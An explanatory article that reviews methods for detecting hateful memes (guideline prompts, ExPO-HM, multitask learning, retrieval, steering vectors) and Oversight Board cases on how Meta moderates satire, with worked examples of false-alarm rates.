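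Pan and colleagues list excessive censorship among the system's common errors. In some cases, it treated parody in a political debate as making light of a serious issue. They don't report how often it flagged harmless satire, and they left out the sarcasm task when they tested the system on GOAT-Bench.

Bhaskar and colleagues provide a harder test, because the FBHM dataset contains counterspeech and ironic praise. U-CoT+ had a macro-F1 of 48.4 on FBHM, which implies that it flagged about 75 per cent of the hateful memes and 77 per cent of the harmless ones. Rules that worked well on older datasets did not help it distinguish hateful memes from harmless ones in FBHM.

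### Training a model to explain first

Rules can also be part of a model's training. Mei and colleagues based their method, ExPO-HM, on how human moderators learn. Moderators study a policy, practise on detailed categories and only then make yes-or-no decisions. In the first stage of ExPO-HM, the model sees each meme with a "policy manual", a short list of attack types or targets with definitions, and learns to choose those that apply.

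In the second stage, the model writes several explanations and answers for each meme, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. At first, the questions cover only detailed categories, such as the attack type and target. Halfway through, the researchers add questions about whether the meme is hateful.

The model's training score depends mainly on whether its answer is correct and in the required format. A smaller reward, worth at most 0.2 points compared with 1 for a correct answer, depends on how certain the model is after writing its explanation. The model earns this reward when it is right and certain or wrong and uncertain, and loses 0.05 points when it is wrong and certain. If this training makes the model uncertain about memes it gets wrong, a platform could send those memes to human reviewers.

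ExPO-HM raised the macro-F1 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Hateful Memes to 81.1, compared with 75.0 for the same model fine-tuned to give only a label. Against the same baseline, macro-F1 rose from 78.1 to 82.3 on MAMI and from 75.6 to 78.7 on PrideMM.

The researchers also tested the method on Hateful Memes by adding its parts one at a time. The policy manual raised macro-F1 for separating hateful from harmless memes by 1.3 points, but raised F1 for attack types by 9.6 points, from 61.2 to 70.8. Written definitions therefore helped the model identify the type of attack much more than they helped it detect one. Training on detailed categories before yes-or-no questions added another 2.6 points to the main score, and the reward for appropriate certainty added 2.7.

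The manual lists mocking as an attack type and defines it as "belittling or making jokes about a group". This definition addresses the kind of mistake Gemini made when it identified ridicule but did not classify it as hate. ExPO-HM reached an F1 of 60.0 on mocking, compared with 18.4 for a simpler version of the training, though the test contained only 29 such memes. But the definition has no exception for jokes about people who promote hate, or for satire that repeats a prejudice to attack it. A model that applied it literally could flag the railing meme for mocking white supremacists.

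The published examples can't show whether ExPO-HM wrongly flags satire, because all nine are hateful memes. In one, a fake news item uses a story about goat DNA to insult Muhammad. The model with simpler training did not flag it, treating it as humorous speculation. ExPO-HM flagged it as humour "at the expense of religious beliefs" but did not identify the insult. If ExPO-HM has learned to flag jokes about religion in general, it might also flag a cartoon about a corrupt bishop.

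The automated scoring of explanations also used only hateful memes, because the reference explanations cover only those. People rated the helpfulness of the explanations at 2.2 out of 4 on average, up from 1.6 with the simpler training. A rating of 2 means a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits.

The most relevant result for satire is on PrideMM, where the F1 for identifying a meme's stance towards the LGBTQ+ movement rose from 60.2 with ordinary fine-tuning to 68.4. A detector needs this ability to distinguish an attack on "transphobes" from an attack on trans people. But the model classified stance and hate separately, and getting the stance right doesn't guarantee a correct hate classification. Since PrideMM also has humour labels, Mei and colleagues could have counted how many humorous, harmless images each version flagged.

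### Learning sarcasm and offence together

A model trained only to detect hate may never learn to recognise sarcasm. Multitask learning trains one model on several kinds of label at once, in the hope that learning one will help with the others. *A Multimodal-Multitask Framework with Cross-modal Relation and Hierarchical Interactive Attention* (Rehman, Raghuvanshi and colleagues, 2025) presents MM-ORIENT, a model trained on the Memotion dataset to classify sentiment, humour, sarcasm, offensiveness and motivation together.

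MM-ORIENT first erases the caption from the picture and fills in the gap, so that the visual features describe only the picture. It then adds the average text features of memes with similar pictures to the meme's own text features, and the average visual features of memes with similar text to its own visual features. Five output layers, one for each task, use the combined features, and training minimises the sum of their errors.

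On Memotion, MM-ORIENT correctly classified the level of sarcasm in 49.4 per cent of memes and the level of offensiveness in 43.6 per cent. This was slightly better than the best earlier multitask model in the comparison, which scored 48.7 and 41.6 per cent. In the test set described in the paper, half the memes have the same sarcasm label, so a program that always gave this label would score about 50 per cent. The comparison used a slightly different selection of memes, but the sarcasm score is still poor evidence that the model recognises sarcasm.

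MM-ORIENT also differs from earlier models in several ways, so its improvement can't be credited to multitask learning alone. The effect of multitask learning is easier to isolate in two older models, because the researchers list scores for each with and without it.

| Model | Sarcasm, alone | Sarcasm, multitask | Offensiveness, alone | Offensiveness, multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMN | 47.2% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
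| MIIM | 45.1% | 48.4% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

Multitask learning improved both models' sarcasm scores but only one model's offensiveness score. It might even increase errors on satire, because the sarcasm and offensiveness labels overlap so heavily in Memotion that a model could learn to treat sarcasm as a sign of offence.

Researchers could check how multitask learning affects this confusion by counting how many sarcastic but inoffensive memes a model labels as offensive before and after it. Rehman and colleagues scored each task separately, so their comparison doesn't show whether this number rose or fell. Herrmann and colleagues tried training on separate labels for tone and content, but their work doesn't show whether the number changed either.

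### Similar memes and local knowledge

A detector can look up labelled memes that resemble the new one instead of learning everything in advance. RA-HMD, an earlier system by some of the researchers behind ExPO-HM, combines two stages of fine-tuning with a classifier that uses retrieved memes. Mei and colleagues report that it reaches a macro-F1 of 80.2 on Hateful Memes, compared with 75.0 for the same base model with ordinary fine-tuning. The extra stage of fine-tuning may account for some of that difference.

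Pan and colleagues, who use the system's earlier name, LMM-RGCL, list its results on datasets it was not trained on. With retrieval, it was 69.3 per cent accurate on Hateful Memes and 81.9 per cent on HarMeme. With a few labelled examples in the prompt instead, it scored 63.5 and 68.1 per cent. The difference was larger on HarMeme, perhaps for the same reason that the guidelines succeeded there. If the system retrieves other jokes about presidents, their labels indicate how the annotators treated such jokes.

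Retrieval is especially weak on satire because satire often resembles the abuse it mocks. For the Gary meme, a system might retrieve ten sincere attacks on foreigners that use the same opening line, and all ten would point to the wrong label. Training can teach the system to treat memes with different labels as less similar, even if they look alike, but this requires a collection that includes correctly labelled satire. If the labels came from searches for "racist memes", retrieval would repeat the errors in those labels.

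To interpret some memes, a model needs general social knowledge more than similar examples. Bhaskar and colleagues list *MemeSense* (2025), a moderation framework that draws on social commonsense, among systems that explain hateful memes or intervene against them. Commonsense could help a model recognise that a new curry house can't abolish Christmas, so the poster may be parody. But the model would still lack the minister's remark that the leaking tent meme responds to.

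Writing the prompt in the meme's own language is a simpler way to try to supply local context, but the results so far are discouraging. It increased GPT-4o-mini's false alarms in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* and made little difference in Bui and colleagues' study. Reasoning in Arabic did not stop Gemini from misclassifying attacks as humour.

Changing the prompt's language may do little if the model still lacks the relevant facts or applies a different rule. Researchers could use the meme about New Year in Cologne to help separate these causes by comparing a German prompt with an English one that adds a sentence about the events of 2015. If only the added sentence changed the verdict, the problem would be missing knowledge, not the prompt's language.

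### Steering vectors

Bhaskar and colleagues tried to improve models on FBHM without changing their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A model processes a meme in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. The researchers add a learned list of the same length, a steering vector, to the hidden state at every layer:

new hidden state = old hidden state + c × α × v

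Here v is the steering vector for that layer, α is a learned number that sets its strength, and c adjusts the strength of all the vectors together. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state needs about 131,000 learned numbers, compared with 29.4 million for the fine-tuning method the researchers tested. The method adds the same vectors for every meme. It requires access to the hidden states, so outside researchers can't use it on commercial models they reach only through an online service.

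Training adjusts the vectors to reduce a loss, a measure of error with two parts. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered model's answer probabilities and those the original model gives when its prompt includes 32 labelled examples. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The second is −ln p, where p is the probability the steered model gives the correct label. The loss is the first part plus half the second.

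The two parts of the loss conflict when the model with examples is wrong. Suppose it gives a harmless piece of counterspeech a 0.8 probability of being hateful, and the steered model gives it 0.6. If the only possible answers are "hateful" and "not hateful", the first part of the loss is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or 0.09. The second is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and half of that is 0.46, so the total is 0.55.

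The loss for this meme is lowest when the steered model's probability of "hateful" is 0.8/1.5, or 0.53, which still gives the wrong label. Minimising the loss also leads to the wrong label whenever the model with examples assigns a probability above 0.75 to a wrong answer.

A model trained to imitate Qwen-3 may repeat some of its false alarms on counterspeech, which Qwen-3 often misclassified even with 32 examples. The researchers could test this by giving the correct label more weight in the loss.

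The table shows results for the three open models before any fine-tuning on older datasets. The shares of memes flagged are calculated from accuracy and macro-F1, as in the earlier FBHM table.

| Model | Macro-F1, before and after | Hateful memes flagged, before and after | Harmless memes flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 46.0 → 72.8 | 71% → 83% | 78% → 38% |
| Pixtral | 41.5 → 58.1 | 97% → 74% | 98% → 58% |
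| InternVL-3.5 | 46.8 → 52.5 | 75% → 98% | 80% → 86% |

With steering, Qwen-3 caught more hateful memes and flagged half as many harmless ones. Fine-tuning it on the same 500 memes raised its macro-F1 only to 46.6, so new data alone doesn't explain the improvement. Steering also made Pixtral, which had been flagging almost everything, more selective. InternVL's overall score rose too, but it caught nearly all the hateful memes by flagging nearly everything, including more harmless memes than before. That would make it worse at handling satire on a platform.

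The 500 training memes come from FBHM itself and use 50 of its templates, only 15 of them harmless. No template appears in both the training and test sets, so Qwen-3 could not have improved by memorising the test jokes. But the same researchers made both sets, using the same functions and target groups, so the vectors may have captured their style of joke and labelling habits as well as a general ability to read irony.

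Results on other datasets suggest that much of the improvement is specific to FBHM. With the same vectors, Qwen-3's macro-F1 rose only from 68.3 to 69.8 on Hateful Memes and fell from 78.6 to 77.4 on MAMI. The researchers also chose a separate value of c for each dataset, whereas a platform receives all kinds of memes together and would need a single value. A stronger test would leave whole functions, such as counterspeech, out of the training set and check whether the model still improved on them.

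FBHM's harmless contrasts and counterspeech provide the most direct evidence on errors related to satire. Qwen-3 correctly classified 25 per cent of these memes as not hateful with 32 examples in the prompt, and 66 per cent with steering. The remaining false alarms included 14 memes about someone who has spent 40 years disliking a group and 13 about a group's haters catching up. The researchers also report that long captions with ironic praise remained difficult. The hateful memes that Qwen-3 still missed included 16 with the same kind of hidden insult as the largest cluster of memes GPT-5-mini missed.

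The next table compares the remedies. A blank in the last column means the published scores described above do not separate satire, or anything similar, from other memes.

| Remedy | Overall result | Evidence on satire |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines in the prompt (U-CoT+) | Macro-F1 from 51.5 to 82.0 on HarMeme and from 70.0 to 72.4 on Hateful Memes | Pan and colleagues describe false alarms on political parody but give no rate |
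| Explaining first, with a policy manual (ExPO-HM) | Macro-F1 of 81.1 on Hateful Memes, against 75.0 for ordinary fine-tuning | |
| Learning five tasks together (MM-ORIENT) | 43.6% correct on offensiveness, against 41.6% for the best earlier multitask model | |
| Retrieving similar memes (RA-HMD) | Macro-F1 of 80.2 on Hateful Memes, against 75.0 for ordinary fine-tuning | |
| Prompts in the meme's language | Little change in agreement with each country's labels | More false alarms from GPT-4o-mini on slang and aggressive words, including in sarcastic memes |
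| Steering vectors, Qwen-3 | Macro-F1 from 46.0 to 72.8 on FBHM | 66% correct on harmless contrasts and counterspeech, against 25% with 32 examples; ironic praise still over-flagged |
| Steering vectors, InternVL-3.5 | Macro-F1 from 46.8 to 52.5 on FBHM | |

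## Satire in platform moderation

Platforms combine detectors with written rules, user reports, human moderators and appeals. A mistake in any of these can remove satire or leave abuse online. Much of the public evidence of such mistakes comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews decisions by Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but can reject them.

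### The "two buttons" meme

The Oversight Board's 2021 decision *"Two buttons" meme* concerns a popular template in which a sweating cartoon character hesitates between two red buttons. In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version with a Turkish flag in place of the character's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." The meme appeared after a thinking-face emoji in a comment on a page that discusses religion from a secular perspective.

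People made the recorded decisions in this case. A user in Sri Lanka reported the comment as hate speech, and two moderators reviewed it. One thought it broke the hate speech rules, and the other thought it broke a rule against mocking victims of serious harm. Facebook removed the comment under the rule about victims. When the commenter appealed, the company upheld the removal but changed the reason to hate speech without telling the commenter.

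Facebook assessed the two sentences separately. It decided that the one denying the genocide did not directly attack Armenians, but that the other called them criminals because of their ethnicity and nationality. Its rules allowed people to share someone else's hate speech to condemn it, but Facebook thought the sweating character could be condemning the statements or embracing them.

A majority of the Board looked at the meme as a whole and disagreed. People generally use this template to point out a contradiction rather than to support either option, and the flag shows whose contradiction it is. The majority also considered the emoji and the Turkish government's position on the genocide. It concluded that the user was attributing both statements to that government to condemn it for denying the killings while also justifying them. This reading is close to Sperber and Wilson's account of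 irony, in which a speaker echoes a view to reject it.

The minority agreed that platforms should protect satire but was not convinced that this comment was satire. The user had told the Board that the comment pointed out "the irony of a particular historical event", which the minority did not consider a proper explanation of the joke. The minority thought satire can be ambiguous, but that it must be clear whether it attacks the Turkish government or the Armenian people. It wanted users to state their intent when the satire isn't obvious. The majority replied that satire loses some of its effect if people have to explain it.

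The Board had help from researchers and language specialists, plus 23 public comments, and its members still disagreed. A moderator with a queue of other posts has much less information. If the meme became training data, the majority's decision would probably become a "not hateful" label, with no record that members disagreed.

### Meta's response

The decision also revealed that Facebook had an unpublished exception for satire, which users could not cite in an appeal if they didn't know it existed. The company had dropped a broader exception for humour after a civil rights audit in 2020, and told the Board that it could not define what people find funny in a way that worked at scale. It kept a narrower exception for content that uses irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity to expose or criticise people, behaviour or opinions.

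The Board made five recommendations. The table gives the company's initial responses, from Meta's *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide* (2023).

| Recommendation | Response in June 2021 |
|---|---|
| Tell users which rule Facebook applied, and let them appeal again if it changes | Agreed that accurate notices matter and would assess how to provide them |
| Publish the satire exception | Agreed to add information about satire to the public rules |
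| Give moderators enough time and access to local teams to assess satire | Promised a satire framework for regional and specialist teams, but could not immediately extend it to ordinary moderators |
| Let users claim an exception when they appeal | Would explore ways to do this |
| Give appeals that claim an exception priority for human review | Needed time to assess the idea |

Meta restored the comment. It had already begun work on the satire framework, consulting academics, journalists, comedians and satirical publications, among others. They told the company that intent is key but hard to assess, and that true satire does not "punch down". On the majority's reading, the two buttons meme attacks a government, so it would pass that test. Declercq's definition of satire does not exclude work that punches down.

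Facebook users have been able to add context to an appeal since August 2023, and Instagram users since November 2023, according to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025). People submitted more than 7.3 million appeals on the two platforms between 1 and 28 February 2024, or about 260,000 a day. At that volume, Meta can't ask a local expert about every disputed joke. The total doesn't show how many users said they were being satirical, or how many of them won their appeals.

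### The current satire rule

Meta has since published its satire exception. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads allows "in certain cases" satirical content that would otherwise break the rules. The post must either satirise the offending elements or attribute them to someone else in order to mock or criticise them. A separate exception allows people to repeat slurs or other people's words in order to condemn them, provided the speaker's intention is clear.

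The satire exception covers a hateful claim only when the meme satirizes that claim. It covers the two buttons meme because, on the majority's reading, the claim about Armenian terrorists is part of what the meme attacks. It would not cover a meme that ridicules a politician's hair while calling refugees rapists, because that meme does not satirize the claim about refugees.

The satire exception appears in the part of the policy that Meta enforces only with additional information or context. This fits Meta's 2021 plan to leave satire to regional and specialist teams. It suggests that the moderator or software making the first decision often won't apply the exception, so satire that repeats a serious attack may be removed until someone with more context reviews it.

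Satire needs the exception only if it would otherwise break Meta's rules, which prohibit less than the Hateful Memes definition covers. The rules protect immigrants only from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons to animals or claims that they are terrorists. Calling immigrants lazy is not one of these attacks, so Meta would probably allow the sofa meme about taxes. A detector that also allowed it would probably be following Facebook's rules correctly, but the Hateful Memes benchmark would count its answer as an error.

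Meta loosened its rules on 7 January 2025. It deleted its bans on expressions of hate or contempt, such as "I despise", and on comparing women to household objects. It also added explicit permission to allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. The satire exception stayed the same, but fewer jokes now depend on it because the rules prohibit less.

### Satire that Meta removed

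In July 2023, an Instagram user posted an invented thread from X, formerly Twitter. In it, a fictional user defends the Ku Klux Klan and claims that Hitler didn't hate Jews, and Elon Musk, who owns X, replies "Looking into this". Meta removed the post under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. The user explained that the joke criticised Musk for engaging with extremists on his platform. Meta restored the post after the Oversight Board asked about it, according to the Board's decision, *Elon Musk Satire*. The decision doesn't specify whether software or a person removed the post.

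In the same decision, the Board noted that Meta had reported carrying out the 2021 recommendation on procedures for satire. Meta had published nothing that would allow the Board to verify this.

The Oversight Board's *Cartoon showing Taliban oppression against women* (2024) describes a similar mistake. A professional cartoonist from the Netherlands had drawn the Taliban to criticise their treatment of Afghan women, and Meta removed the cartoon under the same policy. Meta again reversed its decision after the Board raised the case. These two errors resemble the false alarms on counterspeech in *HateCheck* and FBHM, since both posts depict or quote extremists to criticise someone.

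Platforms can also remove satire under rules unrelated to hate. In *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024), the Oversight Board criticised Meta for over-enforcing its bullying and harassment policy against an image of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz. It called the post a "commonplace satirical image" and warned that removing such posts could make it harder to criticise candidates during an election.

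Automation played a clearer part in removing a cartoon about the Colombian police. Meta keeps banks of banned images, and its software removes new posts that match them. The Verge Today reports that 215 people appealed against the removal and that 98 per cent succeeded. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. The Board warned that matching can multiply the effects of one reviewer's mistake.

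Matching software only checks whether two images are the same, so it can remove satire without misinterpreting it. Better irony detection would not have prevented these removals, but a rule that triggered a review after several successful appeals might have.

In 2020, Facebook removed an article by the Babylon Bee, a conservative Christian satire site, for inciting violence. The item was a written story rather than a meme. In it, Senator Mazie Hirono wants to weigh Amy Coney Barrett, then a Supreme Court nominee, against a duck to find out whether she is a witch, a joke taken from *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*. Facebook later restored the article and called the removal a mistake. Seth Dillon, the Bee's chief executive, said that Facebook had upheld the removal after a manual review. If so, human review failed to correct an error that software may have made first.

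### Abuse that humour did not excuse

The Oversight Board has also overturned Meta's decisions to leave jokes online. In *Image of gender-based violence* (2024), it ruled against Meta for allowing a Facebook post that mocked a woman who had suffered gender-based violence. *Hateful memes video montage* (2024) concerns a video compiling hateful memes. A user reported the video, but Meta removed it only after the Board intervened.

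In September 2026, a claim of satire failed in a case about a video of a Labour councillor in Scotland. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes the clip as realistic and apparently AI-generated. In it, she appears to welcome refugees even if they rape women, on the grounds that white people do so too. The councillor and another person reported the clip, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, either then or when both appealed.

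Meta's specialists reviewed the clip only after the Board selected the case, and they decided to leave it up. They argued that it did not break the hateful conduct rules because it accused some refugees of rape, not all or most of them. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), they cited satire on a separate question, whether the clip needed an AI label. They thought it did not, because it was satirical, had received little attention and did not appear during an election or crisis, and so was unlikely to deceive the public.

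Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes the clip as apparently "intended for comedic effect". Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) records that Meta used the same phrase about a video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar raging about automated phone calls. Comic intent may be a reasonable argument that an exaggerated performance won't fool viewers, but it is a weaker one when a realistic clip appears to show a politician defending something outrageous.

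Most of the Board ruled that the Scottish clip was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought the clip was aimed at the councillor's supposed views, not at refugees. Both readings can be correct. The clip ridicules the councillor for tolerating rape by refugees, and the joke works only if viewers accept that refugees are likely to commit it. Even if the councillor is the main target, the clip seems to fall outside the satire exception because it relies on the accusation against refugees instead of mocking it.

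These cases help show how moderation mistakes happen. Moderators disagreed about the two buttons meme, software repeated a mistake about the Colombian cartoon, and an automated ranking kept the Scottish clip away from human reviewers. The cases don't show how often Meta makes either mistake, because the Board chooses a small number of appeals that it considers important, and its summary decisions, including those about Musk and the Taliban, cover only cases in which Meta has already admitted an error.

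### One million memes

An invented example shows how much harmless material a fairly good detector can flag. Of one million memes, 1 per cent are hateful and 5 per cent are satirical but not hateful. The detector catches 70 per cent of the hateful memes, but it also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the satirical ones and 1 per cent of the rest.

| Kind of meme | Number | Share flagged | Flagged | Passed |
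|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 10,000 | 70% | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Satirical | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Other harmless | 940,000 | 1% | 9,400 | 930,600 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2.6% | 26,400 | 973,600 |

Only 7,000 of the 26,400 flags (26.5 per cent) are correct. Satire makes up 5 per cent of the memes but about 52 per cent of the wrongful flags (10,000 of 19,400). The false positive rate across all harmless memes is just 2 per cent. The detector is 97.8 per cent accurate, while a program that flagged nothing would be 99 per cent accurate.

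The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common hateful memes are. If 5 per cent of the memes were hateful and another 5 per cent satirical, the same detector would flag 54,000 memes, 35,000 of them (65 per cent) correctly. A benchmark in which half or two thirds of the memes are hateful can therefore make a detector look much more precise than it would be on an ordinary feed.

Better handling of satire would help, but it would not solve the problem of false alarms. If the detector stopped flagging satire altogether and still caught 7,000 of the original 10,000 hateful memes, 57 per cent of its flags would still be wrong. These errors would all be ordinary memes, which are so numerous that a 1 per cent error rate produces 9,400 false alarms.

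Human reviewers could correct many of these errors, but probably a smaller share of those involving satire. Suppose they clear 90 per cent of the ordinary memes that the detector wrongly flags, but only half of the satirical ones, because satire is harder to judge. The platform would then remove 940 ordinary memes and 5,000 satirical ones. Wrongful removals would fall sharply, but 84 per cent of those remaining would be satire.

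The 20 per cent rate for satire is an assumption. Models flagged far more of the harmless memes in FBHM, but much satire on a real feed is about football or the weather and looks nothing like hate. A platform would need to label a random sample of its own satirical memes to find its actual rate.

### Waiting for users to report hate

Platforms can also reduce false alarms by checking fewer memes. An Oversight Board decision from June 2026 quotes a 2025 report in which Meta describes relying on users "instead of proactive detection for many violation types, including Hateful Conduct". Proactive detection means scanning posts that nobody has reported.

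Meta is still increasing its use of automation. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, describes restrictions that autumn on the No Kings coalition, a Florida Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. These restrictions did not concern satire.

To illustrate the possible effect of such a change, suppose users report 30 per cent of the hateful memes, 10 per cent of the satirical ones and 0.5 per cent of the rest. The invented detector now checks only the reported memes, with the same error rates as before, and the platform removes whatever it flags.

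| Result | Scanning every meme | Checking only reported memes |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes removed | 7,000 | 2,100 |
| Hateful memes left online | 3,000 | 7,900 |
| Satirical memes removed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Other harmless memes removed | 9,400 | 47 |
| Total removed | 26,400 | 3,147 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 26.5% | 66.7% |

Total removals fall by 88 per cent, but this figure doesn't separate satirical memes from hateful ones. The platform now removes 9,000 fewer satirical memes, which should matter to anyone worried about censorship, but it also leaves another 4,900 hateful memes online.

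The example probably overstates how well the system based on reports works. People are more likely to report satire that looks abusive, and the detector is also more likely to misjudge that kind of satire, so its error rate on reported satire could be well above 20 per cent. People can also report satire because they dislike its politics. Members of a closed group who enjoy the abuse shared there may never report it.

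Real removal totals are even harder to interpret because Meta loosened its hate rules in the same period. A post that says "I despise" a protected group could have been removed in 2024 but allowed in 2025. A fall in removals since January 2025 could therefore come from narrower rules, less scanning, fewer mistakes, fewer reports or less abuse. The totals also don't show how much of the removed content was satire or how much abuse remained.

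Measures of accuracy would be more useful. Meta has told the Board that it has launched an early version of a system to assess the precision of its enforcement and the effectiveness of its reviewers, but by June 2026 it had not shared any results. Even if it did, a single precision figure for hateful conduct would hide the errors on satire, just as the 2 per cent false positive rate does in the invented example.

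### Complaints from both directions

Groups with different politics complain that moderators suppress satire. In *Is Facebook FINALLY Developing Sense of Humor?*, the conservative media-watching site NewsBusters accuses Facebook of repeatedly censoring the Babylon Bee. In *Satire on Facebook* (2023), the Ukrainian civil society organisation CEDEM complains that Facebook treats posts mocking Russia's leadership and invading soldiers as hate speech or incitement and removes them. These examples can't show whether Facebook treats one side worse than another, since that would require comparing similar jokes from each side. But the Board's cases confirm that complaints about suppressed satire are sometimes justified.

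Minority groups face a related problem when they use slurs about themselves in a positive way. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (June 2026) covers five such posts that Meta removed and then restored. In a decision about slurs, the Board argued that ignoring the exceptions for such speech "particularly affects minority and marginalized groups".

Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) describes a set of images from Brazil that celebrates the love stories of older women and includes a reclaimed slur. According to The Advocate, reviewers focused on a single image and removed it, although it did not contain the slur. The Oversight Board describes another case in which two reviewers agreed that an image from a set was hateful. Meta's policy experts then looked at the whole set and restored it. These posts were not satire, but the same error of judging one image apart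 from its set would affect a satirical post in which one image states a prejudice and the next ridicules it.

Other critics argue that moderators are too willing to excuse abuse. PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reports that a majority of the Board found no direct attack on people based on gender identity in two posts, while a minority thought both broke the hate rules in force before January 2025. The dispute was about the threshold for removing posts, not whether these posts were jokes, but a higher threshold also protects jokes that belittle trans people.

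Automated systems can also miss abuse that contains no hateful words. In a separate *Multiple Case Decision*, the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have removed two hateful posts that used emoji. It recommended that Meta audit the training data for its automated hate detection and keep adding examples with emoji. More examples could help detectors catch this kind of implicit abuse. But monkey emoji can also appear in posts that condemn racist football fans, so the training data would need to include those posts too.

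The same group sometimes makes both complaints. CEDEM, which objected to the removal of Ukrainian satire in 2023, also submitted a comment on the Scottish clip, available through the Oversight Board's *Portal de comentários públicos* (2026). It argued that the clip "cannot be reduced to criticism or satire". It is consistent to want Facebook to allow jokes about an invading army and remove a fabricated video that calls refugees rapists.
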